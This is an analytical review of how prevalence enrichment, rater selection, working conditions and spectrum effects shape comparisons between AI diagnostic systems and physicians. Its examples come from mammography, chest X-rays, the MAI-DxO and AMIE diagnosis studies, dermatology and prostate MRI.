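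In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular screening workload of a 14-radiologist hospital practice. They spread the additions over nine months, so prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported noticing. Six of the 14 later read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours.

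The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% in the session. Each of the 15 cancers missed at work was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the session, and seven were found by all six, so the cancers were visible. The false alarm rate was 20% at work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI that missed 20% of these cancers would miss fewer than the radiologists did at work, but more than the same practice's radiologists did in the session.

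Evans and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence was not the only thing that changed. The radiologists knew that the session was an experiment and that no patient depended on their answers. This may have made them less careful, which would strengthen the case for a prevalence effect, but it may also have made them freer to flag doubtful scans.

*The "laboratory" effect (2008)*, another study by Gur's group, found the opposite overall pattern. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. They performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. Both this result and that of Evans and colleagues can be true, because readers can catch more cancers in an experiment and still do worse overall once false alarms are counted. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a laboratory baseline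 overstates human performance.

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectation by showing radiologists identical images and changing only what they are led to expect. *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, by Reed, Ryan and colleagues, tested 22 radiologists on 30 chest images, half of them abnormal. Those who expected more abnormalities moved their eyes differently but were no more or less accurate. However, the study measured accuracy with ROC methods, which are unaffected by a simple change in the threshold for calling an image abnormal. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall (2016)* reports a similar experiment with 33 radiologists, 47 chest images and clinical histories that raised or lowered expectations. Those who expected more disease raised more false alarms.

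*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* argues that telling readers about the even split reduces the threshold distortion that undisclosed enrichment can cause. Disclosure spares readers from guessing the mix partway through, but it does not make them apply the threshold they use at work. The 2016 experiment suggests that disclosure could move them further from that threshold.

### One set of mammograms, two human baselines

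*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows most clearly how the share of positive cases affects a comparison with AI. The study used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years and half from women who stayed healthy. It compared the original screening decision for each mammogram with a new reading by study radiologists and the result from a commercial AI system. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

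The table counts a scan as flagged if either of two radiologists flagged it. The accuracy columns are calculated from the published counts, which are reweighted to a prevalence of 1% in the last column.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy at 50% | Accuracy at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 64% | 96% | 80% | 95% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 84% | 67% | 75% | 67% |
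| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 82% | 96% |

The AI found 20 more cancers and raised two fewer false alarms compared with the original decisions. It found 57 fewer cancers and raised 111 fewer false alarms compared with the study radiologists. Whether the AI beat radiologists at finding cancer therefore depends on which readings serve as the human baseline.

The last column shows why reweighting cannot repair the second baseline. Reweighting the study radiologists' results to 1% prevalence gives them an accuracy of 67%, and so an AI lead of about 29 points. Radiologists working in low-prevalence screening would score about 95%, which reduces the AI's lead to less than one point. Reweighting works for an AI whose threshold stays fixed, but it wrongly assumes that radiologists would judge screening cases the way they judged a set where half the cases were cancer.

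Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did not tell the study radiologists how many scans showed cancer. They think the radiologists gradually realised that the share was high and unconsciously began to flag more scans. That is plausible, but different radiologists did the original readings, and they also knew about any symptoms and past biopsies. The study radiologists had neither this information nor earlier scans.

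A change of threshold alone does not explain the numbers well either. On a bell-curve model fitted to the original decisions, readers whose specificity fell to 67% should have reached a sensitivity of about 95%, but the study radiologists reached 84%. The missing information may account for some of the shortfall, and some cancers diagnosed up to two years later may not have been visible. The same calculation underestimates Evans and colleagues' radiologists, predicting that they would find 77% of the cancers in the experimental session when they found 88%. That prediction is rough because it depends on a false-alarm rate measured on only 50 scans. Still, the two studies together suggest that moving from clinic to experiment changes more than the threshold, and that the other changes do not always help the readers.

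The AI's scores also influenced the readers. When the study radiologists reread the scans at least six weeks later with the scores in view, their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78% and their specificity rose from 67% to 85%, closer to the AI's operating point. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect a related problem if clinics use AI to sort scans into high-risk and low-risk lists, because prevalence would differ between the lists and radiologists might adjust their thresholds in response.

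### The case for enrichment

Despite these problems, most reader studies need enrichment, so the share of positives varies widely. It ranged from 18% to 70% in three chest X-ray studies covered by *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*.

A random sample may contain too few positive cases to compare AI with human judges. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026) tested three general-purpose AI models on 4,813 chest X-rays. The models had to say whether each image showed a breathing tube, a stomach tube or a central line (a catheter in a large vein), and whether the device was in the right place. Of the 1,276 images with a breathing tube, ten (0.8%) showed a misplaced one. Two radiologists had time to read 377 images. A random sample of that size would have contained,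 on average, fewer than one misplaced breathing tube and about three misplaced stomach tubes, too few to compare the models with the radiologists on the errors that endanger patients.

Güzel and colleagues included in their test set all ten misplaced breathing tubes, all 38 misplaced stomach tubes and 80 misplaced central lines, and drew the rest from images with correctly placed devices. The radiologists scored higher than the models in all 42 comparisons, and 33 of the differences were statistically significant. The two radiologists also co-wrote the study, but they did not see the correct answers or the models' outputs. They viewed the same compressed images as the models, on laptops without zoom, which probably lowered their scores. The models included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models now available.

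Enrichment can only use the rare cases that already exist. One model caught six of the ten misplaced breathing tubes in its test set, and with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 31% to 83%. At the rate these cases occurred, collecting 100 would take about 48,000 X-rays.

The full set of X-rays also shows that a model can lead on accuracy while detecting almost no misplaced devices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified nearly every device as correctly placed. It missed every misplaced breathing tube and stomach tube and 98% of the misplaced central lines, yet it won most of the head-to-head accuracy comparisons among the three models on this task. Güzel and colleagues showed this problem using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not depend on the share of positive cases. On that measure, all three models scored close to the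 50% expected from guessing.

The models' specificity for detecting a central line was between 9% and 28% on the main set, where 98% of images showed one, and between 64% and 70% on a Spanish set, where 49% did. Güzel and colleagues attribute the low figures to the extreme prevalence. But prevalence alone could not have changed a model's specificity, because each model received one image at a time and no information about how common central lines were. A more likely cause is the kind of negative image in each set. In the main set, all but three of the 106 images without a central line showed some other device, which a model could mistake for one, while the researchers had deliberately sampled images with no device for the Spanish set. That would be a spectrum effect, which adjusting for prevalence would not remove.

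## How do the choice of human raters and their working conditions change the result?

Microsoft's MAI-DxO led physicians by 14 fewer points on the journal cases when the physicians could use textbooks and online references. The AI's score did not change.

The human baseline depends on the rater pool, meaning who judges the items and how researchers recruited them. A different pool, or the same pool with more time or better tools, can change whether the AI or the humans score higher on the same items.

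### Which people, and which score

Researchers can recruit lay people, generalists or specialists, and beating one group is weak evidence that an AI would beat another. For example, ChatGPT's 25-point lead over crowd workers did not show that it could beat trained annotators. Familiarity with the task can matter as much as a professional title, and this may be true of people who read a lot of machine-written text.

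Specialists may not be the strongest baseline on a test that covers all of medicine, because most cases fall outside any one specialist's field. A fair specialist baseline would send each case to the right kind of specialist and count referral errors in the score. Suppose generalists refer 80% of cases to the right specialty, the specialists there solve 70% of them, and nobody solves the misreferred cases. The overall score would be 56%, rather than the 70% that specialists score in their own fields.

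The researchers must also decide how to summarise the readers' scores in one number. Suppose five readers score 50%, 80%, 80%, 85% and 90%. Their average is 77% and their median is 80%. An AI that scores 79% beats the average only because one reader scored 50%. It scores below the median and below each of the other four readers.

Comparing the AI with the best person is a stricter test than comparing it with the average, but the best score in a group is partly luck. In the 2025 version of Microsoft's study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 21 physicians averaged 19.9% and the best scored 41%. They attempted an average of about 36 cases each. If all 21 had been equally skilled, the top score would typically still have been about 33% by chance. The best physician was therefore probably better than average, but by less than the 21-point gap suggests.

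Time and pay also affect scores. Raters paid a fixed fee per item earn more per hour by hurrying, while a bonus for correct answers rewards care. Either arrangement may differ from a job in which a mistake could harm a patient.

### Individuals and panels

People often make important decisions together, so an AI that beats every individual may still lose to the group. Suppose five people each judge the same yes-or-no items, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

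$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 83.7\%.$$

An AI that scores 80% would beat each of the five by ten points and lose to their majority vote by almost four.

Real people's errors are rarely independent, because the same items tend to fool everyone. Suppose that each of the five is right 90% of the time on half the items and 50% of the time on the other half. Each still averages 70%, but the majority is now right on 99.1% of the easy items and only 50% of the hard ones, or 74.6% overall, so the AI outperforms the panel. This happens even though the correlation between any two people's errors is only about 0.19. Recruiting more people would hardly help, because a panel of any size would still be right on only 50% of the hard items and could not exceed 75% overall. If everyone made exactly the same mistakes, the panel would score 70%, the same as a single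 member.

A panel can do worse than its individual members. On items where each person is more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes the wrong answer even more likely. This is one reason a panel's advantage depends on which items the researchers chose.

Developers can also combine several runs of an AI, but copies of the same model share many of the same errors, so the same limit applies. In Microsoft's 2025 tests, one simulated panel of physicians scored 81.9%. Running several such panels in parallel and having another one choose the final diagnosis raised the score modestly, to 85.5%.

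### Should people and models have the same preparation?

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Firestone (2020) distinguishes a judge's ability from what a particular test lets the judge show. A capable person may fail because the instructions were unclear, the image appeared too briefly or the answer format was unfamiliar. Firestone argues that researchers should equalise such constraints before they conclude that people and machines differ in ability. They can limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

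Unequal preparation can also hide an AI lead. Earlier researchers had found that people handled sentences with several nested clauses more reliably than language models did. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, pointed out that the people had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt containing much less material than the human training, the models consistently outperformed the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first.

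Requiring equal preparation can make the comparison less useful. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI wants to know how it compares with the physicians it employs, who may have ten minutes per patient and no practice with the test's format. If researchers trained those physicians for a week first, the results would not show how they normally perform. Similarly, an AI score that depends on an expert's carefully written prompt is a poor guide to what an ordinary user will get.

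Equal preparation is the fairer way to compare the ability of humans and AI, but ordinary conditions are a better guide to what will happen at work. Testing people under ordinary conditions means letting them use their usual tools and consult their usual colleagues, so physicians working alone and from memory are an odd baseline for that purpose.

### The physicians who faced MAI-DxO

The 21 physicians in the 2025 study practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Like the AI, they questioned the gatekeeper program and ordered tests by text chat. Microsoft set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as they could during the study period. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours for 36 cases.

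Microsoft told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other outside resources. It did so because the journal cases are online, so a search might have turned up the published answer, and because some search engines now display AI-written summaries. But the ban also took away tools that physicians use every day.

Microsoft's developers could also refine their system on 248 earlier cases from the same series, while the physicians did not learn whether their diagnoses were correct and so could not improve from one case to the next. The series contains no healthy patients, and few of its cases resemble a generalist's normal work. A physician who starts with the common explanations, as is sensible in a clinic, probably loses time on cases that a journal chose for their difficulty.

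The physicians also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI's headline score covers all 304. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* notes that the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 cases than on the full set, so comparing both sides on those 56 would have given the AI a somewhat larger lead.

The AI also outperformed the physicians when it spent less than they did. Its most accurate version cost an estimated $7,184 per case, compared with the physicians' $2,963, but a cheaper version scored 79.9% at about $2,400. The physicians worked alone while MAI-DxO simulated a panel, but OpenAI's o3, the model inside MAI-DxO, still outperformed them without the panel. It scored 78.6%, though with much higher test costs.

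o3 also marked the diagnoses, which might raise concerns about the grading. Microsoft's own physicians checked 112 of its marks, half on the AI's diagnoses and half on the humans'. They disagreed with five and thought four of those were too strict.

The table compares these results with those of the 2026 study, which let some physicians use references.

| Cases | Physicians' conditions | Physicians | AI | AI lead, in points |
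|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal, 2025 | No references | 19.9% | 85.5% | 65.6 |
| Journal, 2026 | No references | 22% | 83% | 61 |
| Journal, 2026 | Textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% | 47 |
| Emergency, 2026 | Individual physicians | 47% | 80% | 33 |

The AI's lead falls by 18.6 points from the first row to the third. If the physicians with and without references were equally able and saw similar cases, references account for 14 of those points. The AI's lower score accounts for 2.5, and the unaided physicians' slightly higher score for 2.1. References therefore explain a little under a quarter of the 61-point lead in the 2026 study.

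Access to references raised the physicians' score by almost two-thirds and cut the AI's advantage from 3.8 times the physicians' accuracy to 2.3 times. A subheading in 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report for a Korean news site, describes the AI as 3.7 times as accurate as doctors on rare diseases and in emergencies. That ratio applies only to the comparison with physicians who worked without references on the journal cases, not to emergencies.

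With online access, the physicians could have found the published case or an AI-written summary of the symptoms and scored higher than their own knowledge allowed. If that happened, 36% overstates their diagnostic skill, and the AI's true lead is larger than 47 points.

The emergency cases are closer to what generalists ordinarily see. The AI scored only three points lower on them than on the journal cases, so the gap narrowed mostly because the physicians did better. A 33-point lead is still large, and longer sessions or practice with the chat format would probably not close the gap completely.

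The AI's improvement came mainly from the underlying models. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that Microsoft's simulated panel added a further gain beyond that of the stronger models. The AI's lead is therefore unlikely to be specific to one company's orchestration software.

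### Could a team of physicians have won?

Specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and the study included neither. Several news reports made this point, including Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Microsoft's researchers had raised it in 2025, when they asked whether an AI should be compared with individual physicians or a hospital-like team, and called it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of cases. Microsoft still announced the 2026 results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*, and "superintelligence" suggests a comparison with the best that medicine can do.

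The panel arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a team might add. Suppose five generalists with references each have a 36% chance of solving a case, and their errors are independent. A diagnosis is an open question with many possible wrong answers, so the right one can win a vote without a majority. If wrong answers never coincide, two correct physicians out of five are enough:

$$1 - 0.64^5 - 5(0.36)(0.64)^4 \approx 59\%.$$

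A team that discusses the case might do better, because one member with the right idea could persuade the others. The chance that at least one of the five has it is

$$1 - 0.64^5 \approx 89\%.$$

A team that always recognised the right diagnosis once somebody proposed it would therefore beat the AI's 83%.

Assuming independence is too generous here, because some journal cases would baffle almost any generalist. If each physician instead had a 60% chance of being right on half the cases and a 12% chance on the other half, the average would still be 36%, but the two figures would fall to about 51% and 73%. Even the team with perfect recognition would then score ten points below the AI.

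So a team of generalists would probably close much of the gap and might close all of it. A team with the right specialists should do better still, because its members would be more likely to solve the cases that generalists get wrong. The 2025 study already contains some of the evidence needed for a better estimate. Its physicians gave 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, or nearly 14 per case, so Microsoft could calculate how often at least one physician was right and how often the most common answer was right. Those figures would replace the assumption about independent errors with data, though they would not show the effect of discussion among colleagues.

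### Search tools or an AI assistant

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025), a Google study, had already compared physicians under different conditions on 302 of the same journal's cases. It tested a system called the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE). Twenty clinicians first listed possible diagnoses without help. For each case, one randomly assigned clinician then revised their list using search engines and standard medical resources, while another used those tools and AMIE. A list counted as correct if the right diagnosis appeared among its first ten entries.

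| Who made the list | Right diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search tools | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with search tools and AMIE | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% |

Giving clinicians search tools cut AMIE's lead over them from 25.5 points to 14.7. References had a similar effect in points in Microsoft's study, but AMIE's lead was smaller to begin with, so the search tools removed a larger share of it, about two-fifths. Part of the clinicians' improvement may come from having a second try, since they had all already made a list of diagnoses without help. A second try cannot explain the difference between the two assisted groups, because both had one.

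The design is more useful to a hospital than a comparison between an AI and unaided physicians, because a hospital that already has search engines needs to know what an AI would add to them. Here, AMIE added 7.3 points. The clinicians who used AMIE still scored lower than AMIE did alone, so they must have left out some correct diagnoses that it suggested. AMIE is several generations old, and the gap between clinicians with and without search tools should stay accurate longer than any of the AI's scores.

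AMIE was also compared with primary care physicians, with both holding text-chat consultations with actors who played patients. Language models are built for text chat, whereas most physicians are used to seeing or at least hearing the patient. Identical conditions can therefore favour one side, which is why Firestone allows each side a task suited to it.

### Two physicians and 76 emergency patients

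Most of these comparisons rely on cases that a journal selected. Brodeur and colleagues also included real patients in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (*Science*, April 2026). They gave OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians the written records of 76 people who had come to the emergency department of one American academic hospital. At triage, the first assessment on arrival, o1 identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, and the physicians did so in 55.3% and 50.0%.

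The AI was right on 51 of the 76 patients, and the two physicians were right on 42 and 38. Two equally accurate judges whose errors were unrelated would differ by nine or more patients about 15% of the time, so the AI's lead over the better physician could be luck. Its lead of 13 over the other physician is harder to attribute to luck, since such judges would differ by that much or more only about 4% of the time. If the AI and the physicians tended to miss the same patients, both leads would be stronger evidence of a real difference.

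Two raters are also a very small pool. Their scores differed by four patients, almost half the gap between the better rater and the AI, and a different pair might have scored noticeably higher or lower. Together, the two might have beaten the AI. If their misses were unrelated, at least one of them would have had the right diagnosis for about 78% of the patients, although their combined list of suggestions would be longer and so more likely to include the right one.

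Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* collected responses from five British academics. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build a rival medical model, called the evaluation exemplary for its many physician baselines and blinded comparisons. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey also praised the paper but thought its press release was too optimistic in describing the AI as better at "emergency room decisions". The task was to suggest diagnoses as a second opinion, not to manage a patient in real time.

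Several of them objected that the test used only text. Physicians therefore lost their usual advantage of examining patients and seeing how ill they look, while the AI benefited from examinations by the staff who wrote the records. Faisal added that the cases were curated for teaching, which is a fair criticism of the study's journal cases but not of its emergency patients.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the emergency results do not include an analysis of which patients the AI failed. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly people or those who do not speak English, and the average would not show it. The two physicians' errors might also be concentrated in certain groups, and 76 patients are too few to tell for either the AI or the physicians.

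Brodeur and colleagues were more cautious than some of the coverage. According to Carneiro, their paper does not claim that language models are clinically competent or safe in real care. It also raises the possibility that o1 had seen some test cases in training. The researchers found no significant difference between its results on cases from before and after its training cutoff, so memorisation is unlikely but still possible. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, recommends using such models to supplement physicians' judgement until they have been tested in prospective trials. It describes them as most promising early in care, when information is scarce.

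Another experiment in the paper tested decisions about how to manage patients. Physicians scored 34% without AI and 41% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Xing suggested that the physicians with GPT-4 may have deferred to it unconsciously. The averages fit that explanation but do not establish it, because two judges can get almost the same score by answering different questions correctly. The clinicians in the AMIE study did not defer completely to the AI, or they would have scored over seven points higher. To find out whether physicians think for themselves when they use AI, researchers would have to look at individual answers, especially where the AI was wrong.

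## What do the comparisons in medical imaging show?

A diagnostic test looks more accurate when researchers try it on people who are clearly ill or clearly well. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978. It is an example of the spectrum effect, in which a test's measured accuracy changes with the range of severity or ambiguity among the people tested. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the effect with a pregnancy test. Most women at an antenatal clinic are either definitely pregnant or are friends and relatives who very probably are not, so the test is seldom wrong. The wider population includes some women in the very early stages of pregnancy, which the test is more likely to miss.

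Usher-Smith and colleagues also give a hypothetical example. A test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when researchers compare patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with cold-like symptoms have a bacterial infection, 78% of positive results would be correct based on the first pair of figures, but only 50% based on the second.

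Real studies show a large effect too. Among 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests, those that compared diseased patients with a separate control group reported a diagnostic odds ratio three times as high as those that used a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 16 (4 divided by 0.25). Raising both to about 87% would triple the ratio to 48.

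Human readers also score better on clear cases, so using such cases does not automatically give an AI the lead. The worst comparison is between an AI's score on clear cases and human readers' results in ordinary practice.

*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* reports consistent evidence that case-control designs and the availability of clinical information both affect measured accuracy. Withholding a patient's history deprives physicians of information they could use, but does not affect an AI that reads only the image.

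### Breast screening, from test sets to trials

In January 2020, a Google team published the best-known claim that AI reads mammograms better than radiologists. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek et al., 2020) compared the team's system with the decisions radiologists had originally made in the clinic. In the US data, the AI's false positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower and its false negative rate 9.4 points lower. In the UK data, the differences were 1.2 and 2.7 points.

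The US sample was an enriched set of about 3,100 women from one academic centre, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The UK sample, about 25,900 women from two centres, was much closer to ordinary screening. Two readers examine each mammogram there, and the AI outperformed only the first. It was non-inferior to the second reader and to the final decision after both had read, meaning that it was not worse by more than a preset margin of five points.

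McKinney and colleagues also ran a reader study in which six radiologists judged 500 of the US cases. The AI's AUC was 0.740 and the radiologists' average was 0.625. The abstract reports this 11.5-point lead, but both scores were low. One likely reason for the low scores is that the reference standard counted a mammogram as positive if the woman was diagnosed with cancer within 27 months. Some of those tumours may have been invisible or absent when the mammogram was taken.

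*Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies, whose results differed sharply by study design.

| | Three large studies | Five small studies |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79,910 | 1,086 |
| Women with cancer | 1,878 (2.4%) | 520 (48%) |
| Human baseline | Original screening decisions | Radiologists reading a test set |
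| AI systems less accurate than one radiologist | 34 of 36 | 0 of 5 |

In the large studies, every AI system was also less accurate than the joint decision of two or more radiologists. Freeman and colleagues judged that the small studies had a high risk of bias and were a poor guide to clinical practice. They found no prospective study of accuracy in a screening programme.

The table does not isolate the effect of enrichment, because the two groups of studies also tested different AI systems. Most of the 36 systems were entries in a single open competition, so the figure of 34 is not a failure rate for commercial products. The large studies may also have favoured radiologists. A woman whose mammogram worried the radiologist had further tests, but a tumour that only the AI would have flagged counted as a cancer only if it was found later. Checking positive and negative results by different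 methods is known to inflate measured accuracy, and it more than doubled the diagnostic odds ratio in the same set of 218 evaluations. Here the radiologists' decisions determined which check each woman got.

Test sets can also create a human lead. In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI for Routine Radiology*, Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues (2023) had 204 radiologists from 11 countries read chest images and mammograms without any clinical history. The radiologists had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for eight commercial AI systems. The researchers calculated the human figure from the median of several radiologists' scores for each case, which makes it a kind of vote, although they present it as the accuracy of an average radiologist. They also dropped any case that most radiologists had marked as undefined, and both choices favor the radiologists. They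 averaged the AI systems' scores too, but only two to four systems covered each type of image.

Prospective studies avoid much of this, because they enrol women as they arrive for screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as having moved from proof of concept to randomised evaluation in a decade.

The most direct prospective test of AI as an independent reader is *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023). Two radiologists and an AI each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm, and radiologists discussed every mammogram flagged by at least one of the three. The two radiologists' flags led to the detection of 250 cancers and the AI's flags to 246, which met the study's standard for non-inferiority. Flags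 from one radiologist plus the AI led to 261. The AI matched a pair of radiologists on ordinary cases, although people still decided which of its flags to act on.

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then most mammograms went to one radiologist and the riskiest went to two. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

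| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. Fewer cancers surfacing between screenings would be the best sign of benefit, because those are the ones that screening failed to catch, but the fall from 93 to 82 could easily be chance. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. The trial still gives strong evidence that radiologists can work faster with AI without missing more cancers. It does not measure whether the AI outperforms radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

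A larger German study supports the same conclusion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 463,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The design was weaker because radiologists could choose when to use the AI, so the two groups of mammograms may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment did not remove.

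### Skin cancer, with and without the patient

*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) compared an AI with 21 to 25 dermatologists on each of three sets of images. A biopsy had confirmed each lesion as either a cancer, such as a melanoma, or a particular benign lookalike, such as an ordinary mole. The dermatologists saw only the image and said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion or reassure the patient. The AI did at least as well as the average dermatologist. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer showed that, for one of the three sets, this average understates the dermatologists' skill.

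Dermatologists normally see patients in person, so they can touch a lesion, ask how long it has been there and look at the rest of the skin. In *Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant skin neoplasms in comparison with dermatologists*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters. They ran one unmodified algorithm on photographs of 10,426 biopsied lesions from a hospital in Seoul and compared its diagnoses with the first impressions that 65 physicians had recorded after examining those patients. Separately, 44 dermatologists judged small batches of the same cases from photographs alone.

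| Comparison | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | Dermatologists | 65.8% | 85.7% |
| Photographs only | Algorithm | 66.9% | 87.4% |
| Full examination | Physicians | 70.2% | 95.6% |
| Full examination | Algorithm, from photographs | 62.7% | 90.0% |

In the photograph test, the algorithm and the dermatologists performed about equally well. The physicians who had examined the patients did better than the algorithm on both sensitivity and specificity, so a different operating point cannot explain their lead. Over the full set of 1,222 cancers and 9,204 benign lesions, the algorithm would miss about 90 more cancers than the physicians and raise about 500 more false alarms.

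Different people supplied the two human baselines, and some of the physicians may have been better. Their cases were probably not much easier, since the algorithm's results were similar in both comparisons. The set also has a spectrum problem that neither baseline removes. It includes only lesions that worried a physician enough to take a biopsy, so it leaves out the harmless spots that physicians dismiss at a glance.

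Menzies, Sinz and colleagues (2023) ran a prospective trial in specialist clinics in Australia and Austria, described in *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and management of pigmented skin cancer in secondary care*. On 172 suspicious pigmented lesions, 84 of them malignant, one AI was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the specialists, a difference that was not statistically significant (confidence interval −6.9 to 9.2), and 21.5 points more accurate than novice physicians. A second AI, which had outperformed people in earlier experiments, was 11.6 points less accurate than the specialists.

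That second result shows that an AI's lead in an experiment may not hold in the clinic. The lead over novices matters as much, because many patients first show a mole to someone without specialist training. However, nearly half of these lesions were malignant, a far higher share than a family doctor would see, so the trial doesn't show how many false alarms the AI would raise in family practice.

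### Prostate MRI and the two sets of radiologists

PI-CAI, an international study of prostate cancer detection on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), also tested one AI against two human baselines (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*). In the reader study, 62 radiologists from 20 countries judged 400 examinations. The AI's AUC was 0.91 and the radiologists' was 0.86. At the radiologists' average sensitivity of 89.4%, the AI raised half as many false alarms as they did, with a specificity of about 79% compared with their 57.7%.

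Saha and colleagues then used all 1,000 test examinations to compare the AI with radiologists' readings from routine care. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, the AI's specificity was 68.9% and the radiologists' was 69.0%, so the result changed from a clear AI lead to a tie.

The radiologists in routine care had the patient's history, earlier scans and test results, and colleagues to consult. They also knew their own hospital's scanners. Those in the reader study had much less information, and most were looking at images from unfamiliar hospitals. But part of the difference may come from the reference standard. The original readings helped decide who had a biopsy, so a tumour that the original radiologist overlooked was less likely to be counted as a miss. Follow-up over several years catches some of those tumours but probably not all, so the tie may slightly understate the AI's performance.

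Even so, the reader study's result does not apply to hospitals like those that supplied the scans. It is more relevant to a hospital where a radiologist reads scans alone, with little patient history and no specialist colleagues.

### An examination with unreadable images

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. After those five years, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues entered a commercial AI for part of the examination that UK radiologists must pass, in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022). Claims of expert-level performance have continued. 新智元 announced "the world's first expert-level" general imaging AI in *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), while conceding that AI had not taken over radiology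 in the decade since Hinton's prediction.

Shelmerdine and colleagues compared an AI with 26 radiologists on ten mock examinations of 30 radiographs each, about half of them normal, with a pass mark of 90%. The radiologists had all passed the real examination within the previous year. The AI's makers had trained it on chest and limb radiographs, so it returned no usable result for 41 images, mostly of areas such as the spine, skull and abdomen. Its overall score depends on how the examiner counts those images.

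| Treatment of the 41 images | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 79.5% |
| Count the AI's answer as "normal" | 77.3% |
| Count the AI's answer as "abnormal" | 73.7% |
| Mark them wrong | 68.7% |

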